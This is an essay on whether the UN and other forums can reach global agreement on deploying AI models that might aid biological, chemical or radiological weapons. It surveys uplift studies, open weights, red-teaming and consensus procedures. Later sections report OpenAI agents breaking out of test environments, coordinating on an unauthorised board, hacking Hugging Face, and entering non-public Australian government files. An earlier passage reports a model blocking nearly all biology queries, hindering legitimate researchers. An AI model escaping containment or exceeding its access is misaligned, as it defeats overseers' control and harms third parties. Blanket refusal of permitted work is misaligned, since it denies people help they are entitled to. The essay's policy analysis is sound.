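# Whether the United Nations or similar forums can build a global consensus on deploying powerful AI models safely

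## The question, the models and the forums

Governments have begun to discuss, at the United Nations and in smaller groups, how companies should release artificial intelligence (AI) models that might help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. A company in one country might train a model that gives real help with a pathogen and put it on the internet. Someone in a second country could then use it, and an outbreak could start in a third, but only the first country's government would have direct legal authority over the company. The question is what the three governments could agree beforehand, and in which forum.

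In September 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said that it had banned and reported the accounts. The Greek news site enikos.gr, summarising an analysis in the *New York Times*, reported that Anthropic's models had received requests about pathogens from abroad, apparently from state laboratories. The judgement that the work could support weapons is Anthropic's own. The company was able to make it partly because Claude runs on a closed system under its oversight, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes its model Kimi K3 for anyone to run on their own machines, so it would have had little chance of noticing if the same people had used that model instead.

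### The models

Claude and Kimi K3 are foundation models, meaning AI models that developers train on very broad data and that users can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest general capability of its time. As more capable models appear, a model can drop out of this category without losing any of its abilities, which matters for any text that should last more than a year or two.

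Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what output it gives for an input. An open-weight model's weights are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, stresses that such a release is irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

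The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. Steph Guerra, who runs research on AI and biotechnology at the American policy institute RAND, describes newer tests in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Her team found that several open-weight models were "quite comparable" to frontier models and that their protections were cheap and easy to remove. Some gap remains, as Moonshot itself places Kimi K3 behind the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but a lag of some months gives governments little time to prepare.

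The case for open weights is still serious. Researchers and firms that cannot afford to train a large model can study an open one, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it without sending private data abroad. In July 2026, more than seventy companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while conceding "real and distinct risks". This argument will come up early in any global negotiation, because most countries do not train frontier models and would see a ban as a loss of access.

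The weapons at issue are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Chemical weapons use toxic substances, biological weapons use germs or poisons of biological origin, and radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

Whether a model adds to the danger depends on its uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools that person has. An uplift study therefore measures the difference between two groups, one with the model and one with, say, only an internet connection. A model that recites a textbook may give no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Guerra adds that information is one small step of many, since an attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

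Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a capable model from being misused or stolen. Some are part of the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are added around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, checks on customers' identities, and protection of the weights. None can reliably stop a determined attacker, and Guerra says this is true of closed models too. With a closed model, though, the company hosting it can repair a safeguard after it fails.

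### Safe, secure, and deployed

Diplomatic texts tend not to distinguish "safe" from "secure", and specialists disagree on where to divide them. Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety and reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks. For an agreement between governments, it is more useful to limit safety to the model's own failures and to count misuse and theft of the model under security. Those failures include a wrong answer to an honest question, an action nobody asked for and, at the extreme, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it.

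The reason for separating malfunctions from misuse and theft is political. No government gains from a model that malfunctions, so engineers from rival countries can share what they know about malfunctions with fairly little suspicion. Misuse and theft raise more suspicion because the culprit may be another government in the talks.

A company that never publishes its model's weights may still lose them to theft, and the result would resemble an open-weight release that nobody had prepared for. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Safe and secure deployment therefore means making a model available only when its developer adequately controls the model's own failures, its misuse and the theft of its weights.

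"Deployment" can mean at least four different acts, and they leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

| Kind of deployment | Who can use the model | What the developer can do after a problem appears | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Change it or switch it off | What the company chooses, or the law obliges it, to disclose |
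| Access for selected users | Customers, researchers or auditors whom the developer has approved | Withdraw access from one user or from all | Reports from the approved users, if they may publish |
| Public access through a provider | Anyone who opens an account | Monitor use, ban accounts, repair safeguards for everyone at once | User complaints, independent tests, press coverage |
| Release of weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Publish a better version, which nobody has to adopt | The model itself, but hardly any of its uses |

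Debates about weapons focus mostly on the release of model weights, and companies' internal use of their models is easier to overlook. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and connect them to code and systems that customers cannot access. The main CBRN worries about internal use are disloyal employees and theft.

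The wording of an agreement would decide whether it covered a company's internal use of its own models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, found that the legal term "deploy" could mostly be read as covering more than public or commercial release. In Kwon and Casper's comparison, the European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, while a bill before the United States Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would apply only when a system leaves the company. Two governments could therefore sign the same text on "deployment" and have different obligations.

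### What each forum can do

All member states sit in the United Nations General Assembly, and each has one vote, whatever its size. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to members or to the Security Council, but members do not have to follow them. Recommendations on international peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count towards the total.

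The Assembly can create and fund bodies on its own authority. In August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel of forty experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all governments. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) has scheduled the next session for New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share practices, and it has no power to license or forbid a model.

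The Security Council can bind every UN member, because all of them agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. (The Charter requires their "concurring votes", but in practice an abstention does not block a decision.) Before imposing measures, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as interrupting trade and communications. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and a government could well argue that licensing software is one of them, but the Council's coercive measures are exempt from that rule. The Council is therefore the one UN body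 that could order a country to restrain its AI companies, but the United States and China, where the leading companies are, can each veto such an order.

A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that join it. A conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office. None of the states with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and the treaty does not bind them. An AI treaty would have the same gap if the countries that host the main developers did not join.

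Forums outside the UN include fewer countries but can act faster. They include the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023; the G7, a group of seven rich democracies; the G20, which brings together most of the largest economies; the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that drafts common standards; and BRICS, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and later enlarged. Two governments can also talk directly. The G20 includes both China and the United States, but the G7 and the OECD lack China, and BRICS lacks the United States. These meetings usually produce political pledges, which depend on each government's willingness to carry them out at home.

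### What consensus means

In the UN, consensus is a procedure in which the chair proposes to adopt a text without a vote and no state formally objects. The organisation's lawyers firmly hold that this is not the same as unanimity, according to opinions collected by the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission (2007). A state may dislike half of a text and have its reservations put on record, but still allow the text to be adopted.

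In 2018 a UN conference on small arms approved its final document by 98 votes to none, with no abstentions. Ebo and Prizeman do not count the result as consensus in the strict sense, because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and those paragraphs had gone to a vote.

Majority voting prevents a single state from blocking a decision. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, on the export of conventional weapons, because its negotiators had to work by consensus. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later with 154 votes in favour, 3 against and 23 abstentions. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that can act only by consensus, has not held a substantive negotiation for more than 25 years.

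Adopting a text by consensus gives it no extra legal force, but it has political value because negotiators treat the wording as settled and reuse it later. That value has become less certain because states now "dissociate" themselves from passages they dislike while letting the whole text pass. The United States did this in July 2025 with four paragraphs of a UN report on the security of information technology. States could therefore formally reach a "global consensus" on AI models even if a leading AI power had announced that parts of it did not apply to itself.

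### Five levels of agreement

How much an agreement between states commits anyone to is a separate question from how its text passes. Agreements can usefully be divided into five levels of commitment, from shallow to deep.

The shallowest level of consensus is shared evidence. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, but this doesn't commit them to cutting emissions. The next level is shared principles, as when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. That declaration did not itself remove any warheads. Shared thresholds are more specific than principles because they set a number or a test. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, calls for the greatest restraint in exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at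 least 300 kilometres, though no treaty obliges its members to comply. Shared rules are binding. A protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons forbids its parties to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it doesn't create a body to carry out inspections. At the deepest level, the parties can check on one another. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side's missiles being destroyed.

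In the case of the model that helps with a pathogen, the three governments would share evidence if they accepted the same uplift studies. They would share a principle if they agreed that no developer should make such help available to the public, and a threshold if they also agreed on which test result counts as such help and which safeguards it calls for. A shared rule would oblige the first government to stop the company from publishing the weights of a model above that threshold, and verification would let the other two find out whether it had. States can start with any of these. They banned blinding lasers without setting up inspections, and missile exporters agreed on numerical thresholds without a treaty.

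## How far models help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons

Governments looking for shared evidence to start from would find a good deal on biological weapons, much less on chemical weapons and hardly any on radiological ones. Nearly all of it comes from studies of something safer than a weapon. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers who test AI assistance with weapons, or publish what they find, may break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often study harmless stand-ins instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria or making a medicine, so readers have to judge how far the results apply to weapons. Data on how states use AI is often secret.

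### Tests, red teams and trials

The cheapest studies compare a model's answers to test questions with those of experts. SecureBio, an American non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, reports that virologists answering within their own specialties got about 22% right and the leading model 43.8%. Later models have scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

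Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, better than the experts but only about half of what the latest models scored on their own. The novices evidently failed to obtain many of the good answers, or did not trust them. A high score therefore shows that a model can give sound advice when an expert has framed the question, but not that a beginner would get the same advice, let alone carry it out.

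Newer tests use agents, models that operate software and work through several steps without supervision. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks, leading agents matched or outperformed human experts. Chan and colleagues also report that in three laboratory checks, a model's scripts directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. Someone with access to such a robot would need less manual laboratory skill.

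In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the *New York Times* that one chatbot's answers included an attack scenario with steps he had not asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

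Red-teaming is good at finding safeguards that fail, but it measures uplift poorly. Relman could tell a good answer from a bad one, which a novice often could not, and nobody attempted the same task without a model for comparison. RAND once made that comparison by having some participants plan an attack with a model's help and others without it. According to Chan and colleagues, the study found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, though companies have long since replaced the models it used.

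Few developers run controlled trials, which measure uplift directly by comparing two groups. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one, though the comparison evidently did not cover an older OpenAI trial. Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory.

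| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with a model, against the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with its model GPT-4 | 100 people | Written answers about creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon | Substantial help, in the judgement of Bengio and colleagues |
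| Zhang | Novices | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

The two 2026 results are consistent if models help much more with on-screen analysis than with laboratory work, which is how Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence. They also warn against comparing the estimates directly, because the tasks differ and scoring accuracy is not the same as measuring whether someone grew a living cell culture.

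### The laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, the 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They had hardly any laboratory experience and worked without human guidance. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' safety filters, so the trial tested how much they could help a novice rather than how well the filters worked.

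Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether the models helped.

The researchers had planned for far more successes, about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could make novices somewhat less successful or more than double their success, but a gain above that range is unlikely. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

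Other results suggest that models helped modestly. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with models became somewhat less confident in them, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped.

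The study's conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the steps. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

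Two later analyses question how reassuring this result is. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a lack of hands-on skill is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory technique. This is a judgement by SecureBio's scientists, who work on these risks professionally, rather than a measurement. The trial's control group offers some support for it, as more than half learned to grow cells to the required standard using only the internet.

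Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at one task whose first step, choosing components, can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with models had chosen the right components and that most had then failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 who had both the right components and the right method, of whom 12 succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure that others had attributed to inexperience. The 29 may have been abler than the other participants, so their 41% success rate probably overstates how well the others would have done. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

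Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models by early November 2026. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI models, observes that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and their participants had received two new models while the sessions were still running.

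The trial therefore leaves open how dangerous later models could be. It was too small to rule out a useful gain even from the models it tested, and developers may be able to fix the errors that held those models back. However, better advice does not necessarily improve laboratory work, and only another trial could establish how much it does.

### What developers and public bodies have found

Developers began to add safeguards before they had proof of danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry in July 2025, which it called a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence". Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier because it could not rule out that further testing would show dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning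 for chemical and biological risk. A government that cites these ratings as proof that models help people build weapons is overreading them, because they show only that the companies could not rule out the risk.

Anthropic's findings in 2026 were more definite. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and in the one for Mythos 5, from June 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1, a level that concerns known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gave the same two ratings, again with some uncertainty about the second.

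Mythos and Fable are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable is the version for general use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The block also affected biologists with legitimate questions.

Nearly all of this is self-reported. The company that sells the model also chooses the tests and interprets the results, and outsiders can check little of the work. The company has an incentive to give a low rating, which makes release easier, but also a high one, which advertises a powerful product. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September rating, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test the group knew of dated from May.

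Government institutes provide some evidence that is independent of developers. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic material, according to Hindustan Times. The finding supports developers' claims about what their models know, though someone would still have to carry out the protocols. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. This public laboratory will therefore depend partly on the companies whose models concern it.

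The two international scientific reports are more cautious than the companies. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote before Hong and colleagues published, concluded that tests and small trials suggest AI helps substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies would have to confirm this. They found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk. The General Assembly's scientific panel covered the subject more briefly in the summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The summary lists biotechnology among the fields, including fraud and cybersecurity, in which advanced AI may allow novices to do harm. This is a shared statement that the danger is possible, without a numerical estimate of the risk.

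### Where the obstacle lies for each weapon

The main obstacle to making biological weapons has been a lack of skill. Many of the materials and machines are also used in ordinary research, so governments can't simply ban them, and a living agent can multiply from a small amount. Chan and colleagues find that practical know-how and physical execution are still substantial barriers. They regard DNA synthesis, which turns a sequence on a computer into a molecule, as the natural place for a check, because companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders. AI may weaken that check too, since screening systems compare orders with known dangerous sequences, which a newly designed sequence may not resemble.

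Specialised models can already design simple viruses. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, which learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the resulting viruses worked. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen and then tested it.

How much a model's help matters depends on who is using it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are very rare and that the people who want to commit one seldom have the training. Those who fear AI most, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, think it will lead to more people having both the motive and the ability.

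Chan and colleagues expect a model to add less to the abilities of states and groups with similar resources, but they think even a small gain could have greater consequences because these actors have specialists and laboratories to put it to use. Hong and colleagues tested novices, while Anthropic's June 2026 warning was about well-resourced actors, so a reassuring result for one group does not refute a worrying result for the other.

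With chemical weapons, more of the difficulty lies in the materials. A toxic chemical does not multiply, so an attacker must make or steal enough of it, often from ingredients that governments regulate, without being poisoned. An attacker also needs knowledge. In one well-known demonstration, scientists needed only hours to repurpose a drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of known and new toxic molecules. An attacker would still have to produce them. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, and legal barriers make it hard to test whether AI-designed toxins would work.

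Almost all the difficulty of building a radiological weapon lies in getting the material. The weapon requires a strong radioactive source, which governments license and guard and a model cannot supply. A model might still help with planning, but there is very little public evidence on whether it does. Bengio and colleagues' discussion of weapons covers biology and chemistry. The CBRN section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes mainly biological threats, and the tests it covers concern biology. Anthropic's later ratings, CB-1 and CB-2, refer by name only to chemical and biological weapons.

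An agreement that treated CBRN weapons as one category would apply findings from biology to weapons for which hardly anyone has published tests of AI models. Some radiological research may be secret, and the governments that hold it would then have to decide whether to share it with the others.

### What open weights add

A company can restrict a closed model after a worrying result, but this is effective only until an open-weight model of similar ability appears. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

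If the same lag held for biology, an open model with abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, would have followed by about the end of that September. An open counterpart to Mythos 5, which has a CB-1 rating, would be due around October 2026. These dates are rough, because Epoch AI's figure is for general ability and a model good at coding may be weak in virology. Some users also could not afford the hardware needed to run the largest open models. Even so, the safeguards on a closed model would probably delay wide access to a given ability by months rather than years, so the ability could spread between the first two sessions of the Global Dialogue, which are ten months apart.

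Leaving dangerous material out of an open model's training data seems more robust than adding safeguards that users can remove, because the model never learns the material, but further training can restore some of the missing ability. The developers of Evo 2 excluded data on viruses that infect humans. Another team then trained the model further on such data and recovered part of the missing ability, though Chan and colleagues describe the result as modest. The exclusion still had some value because anyone who wanted that ability had to do extra work.

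Apart from RAND's tests, there are few measured results for open models. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had all published model weights, but none had reported a trial with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison. Hong and colleagues used only closed models, but ran them without safety filters, so the study's result is perhaps the best available guide to how much an open model of mid-2025 ability would help a novice.

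Specialised biological tools are more open still. Researchers counted 1,107 of them across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Thirteen of the 57 (23%) had high potential for misuse, and eight of those thirteen (61.5%) were fully open source. Another survey, which Bengio and colleagues cite, found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Many such tools are small compared with frontier models and cannot hold a conversation, but an agent can now operate some of them for a user. An agreement that covered only frontier models would leave these tools out.

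## The argument that these risks transcend political systems

Advocates of a global agreement often begin with interests rather than values. A one-party state and a democracy may disagree about elections, courts and the press, but an epidemic that a terrorist started could kill people in both. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The harm crosses borders.
2. No form of government gains when terrorists or criminals obtain such weapons.
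3. No state can prevent this by acting only at home.
4. States with opposed political systems therefore share an interest in preventing it.

The conclusion, step 4, is modest, since governments can share an interest without acting on it together. It still depends on the three premises, which hold much better for some CBRN weapons than for others.

### Who makes the argument

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, made this argument to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described a threat that no member would choose, that none could contain alone, and "that does not respect the borders we defend". He was speaking mainly of AI agents that had acted against instructions, but his list of global threats also included catastrophic misuse, "for example by terrorists",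 concentrated power and loss of control. He ended with a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago who have the same hopes and worries. Their governments may still give those worries different priorities.

Two heads of American AI companies made a similar argument at the same meeting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone, according to The Indian Express. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI recalled that rival countries had cooperated on powerful new technologies before, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Both men's companies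 sell AI, and both men would presumably prefer rules that also bind their foreign competitors.

Scientists have made the argument for longer. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. The group has met five times, in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026), according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

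The Beijing meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists things no AI system should do, such as "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The signatories cited the Cold War, when coordination between scientists and governments helped avert nuclear catastrophe. They also presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice the group described AI safety as a global public good, the phrase behind the title of Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Economists use the term for something that benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it.

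The London declaration is the closest of these texts to the four steps. According to Tsinghua University's summary, the signatories asked states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and to coordinate to prevent it. They expected people with minimal technical ability to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought biological misuse would follow soon after.

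Two arms control organisations, the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), reached a similar position in February 2026. In their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, they called the prevention of biological misuse by non-state actors "a challenge that no country can manage alone". Among other things, they asked governments to assess new risks jointly and to require screening of DNA orders and the customers who place them. They also said that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones.

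The IDAIS red line refers to "actors" of any kind, so it would cover a government's own weapons designers. But the NTI and CACDA text refers to "non-state actors", so neither government has to answer questions about its own laboratories.

These endorsements are less independent than their number suggests. Bengio co-founded IDAIS, led the international report, spoke to the Council and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Researchers who attend safety dialogues also tend to be worried already, and none of these researchers can commit a government. R. David Edelman, an American who has taken part in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua for seven years, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over what such experts conclude. The joint statements are therefore good evidence that informed people in both systems find the argument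 sound, but weaker evidence that their governments do.

### Which harms cross borders

A contagious pathogen fits the first premise almost perfectly. Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, despite closed borders and cancelled flights. AI tools could help someone design a pathogen that spreads more easily between people than natural ones, according to NTI's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025). NTI thought this might be feasible within a few years if developers did not add enough protections, though it called the timeline uncertain.

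However, many biological weapons are not contagious. Anthrax kills people who inhale enough spores but rarely spreads from person to person, and toxins such as botulinum never do. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves anthrax and misuse by states for separate analysis. A diplomat relying on the first premise should make the same distinction, because estimates of the harm from an engineered virus do not apply to anthrax.

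Chemical and radiological attacks fit the premise poorly. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, all of them in Tokyo. A radiological device would contaminate a district, perhaps for years. Wind or water might carry some material further, but most of the direct harm would stay near the site. Foreign governments would face indirect effects such as lost trade, frightened travellers and casualties among their citizens abroad.

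In these cases, all states are exposed to the same kind of attack, since a model that helps an attacker in one city can help an attacker in any other. Governments have cooperated for similar reasons against aircraft hijacking and counterfeit money. But a government that considers itself an unlikely target has less reason to make sacrifices to protect others, and other governments cannot credibly claim that every attack abroad will eventually reach its people.

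AI crosses borders more easily than most weapons do, and two incidents in 2026 gave governments examples. In July a group of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode in a brief, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In June another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and accessed public and non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters about it in New York on the day of the Council meeting, The Indian Express reported. The Center on International Cooperation describes the target as a database of health statistics.

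Both incidents were failures of the model itself rather than misuse. Nobody was trying to obtain a pathogen or a toxic chemical, so the incidents are not evidence of how much a model would help someone who was. Only the Australian case clearly crossed a national border, because the other involved Hugging Face, which is also an American company. The Australian case supports the first premise for loss of control, because an American company's agent could reach Australian government files, and Australia had no direct authority over the company's testing or safeguards.

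### Who gains, and what one state can do alone

The second premise is nearly true of contagious pathogens, because nobody can confine them to a target, but it has more exceptions for other risks. A government that arms militant groups abroad might benefit from a chemical attack on its enemy's capital, but it could not be sure that a contagious virus would stay there. Criminals are a more general problem, since a group that could threaten to release a pathogen could extort money from any government.

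The third premise is hard to dispute if it means that no state can eliminate the danger on its own, because a model's weights can reach a country whose government would never have approved their release. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) make this argument in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum. They write that national rules "struggle to impose effective constraints, yet no nation can remain unaffected". Zeng works in Beijing and Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge, but most of the contributors come from Chinese companies, universities and institutes.

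Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Council that the company had defended itself against the July attack with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express. This legitimate use shows that restrictions can hinder defenders. But an attacker could switch models just as easily, so one country's strict safeguards protect people only to the extent that models from other countries are also safe.

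The premise is doubtful if it means that a state cannot reduce the danger much by itself. A government can watch for unusual outbreaks, stockpile vaccines, guard its radioactive sources and require DNA suppliers on its territory to check their orders. These measures help whichever model an attacker used, and rich countries can afford more of them. All states may share an interest in reducing the danger, but only a few governments can restrain frontier developers. The difference in wealth matters for the argument because those few, whose cooperation is most needed, are roughly the states best able to protect themselves alone.

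### Objections and replies

Some governments may want these weapons for themselves. Press reports suggest that some of the pathogen requests Anthropic's models received from abroad came from state laboratories, though such a laboratory may be studying a germ to defend against it. A government with a secret weapons programme would lose something under an agreement, so it cannot share an interest in every kind of restraint. Defenders of the argument can reply that this government still wants to keep the weapon from everyone else. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union, each with thousands of nuclear warheads, promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop other countries from acquiring any.

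The reply is convincing for rules on what companies may offer the public, but much less so for rules that would open a government's own laboratories or models to outsiders. A state with something to hide would resist those rules. States can therefore share an interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists and still strongly want to avoid inspection.

Governments also disagree about what makes a model unsafe. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, SAC/TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2024. The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as "safety" in the document's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The requirements include an assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software, so the committee evidently treats some questions of industrial dependence as matters of *anquan*.

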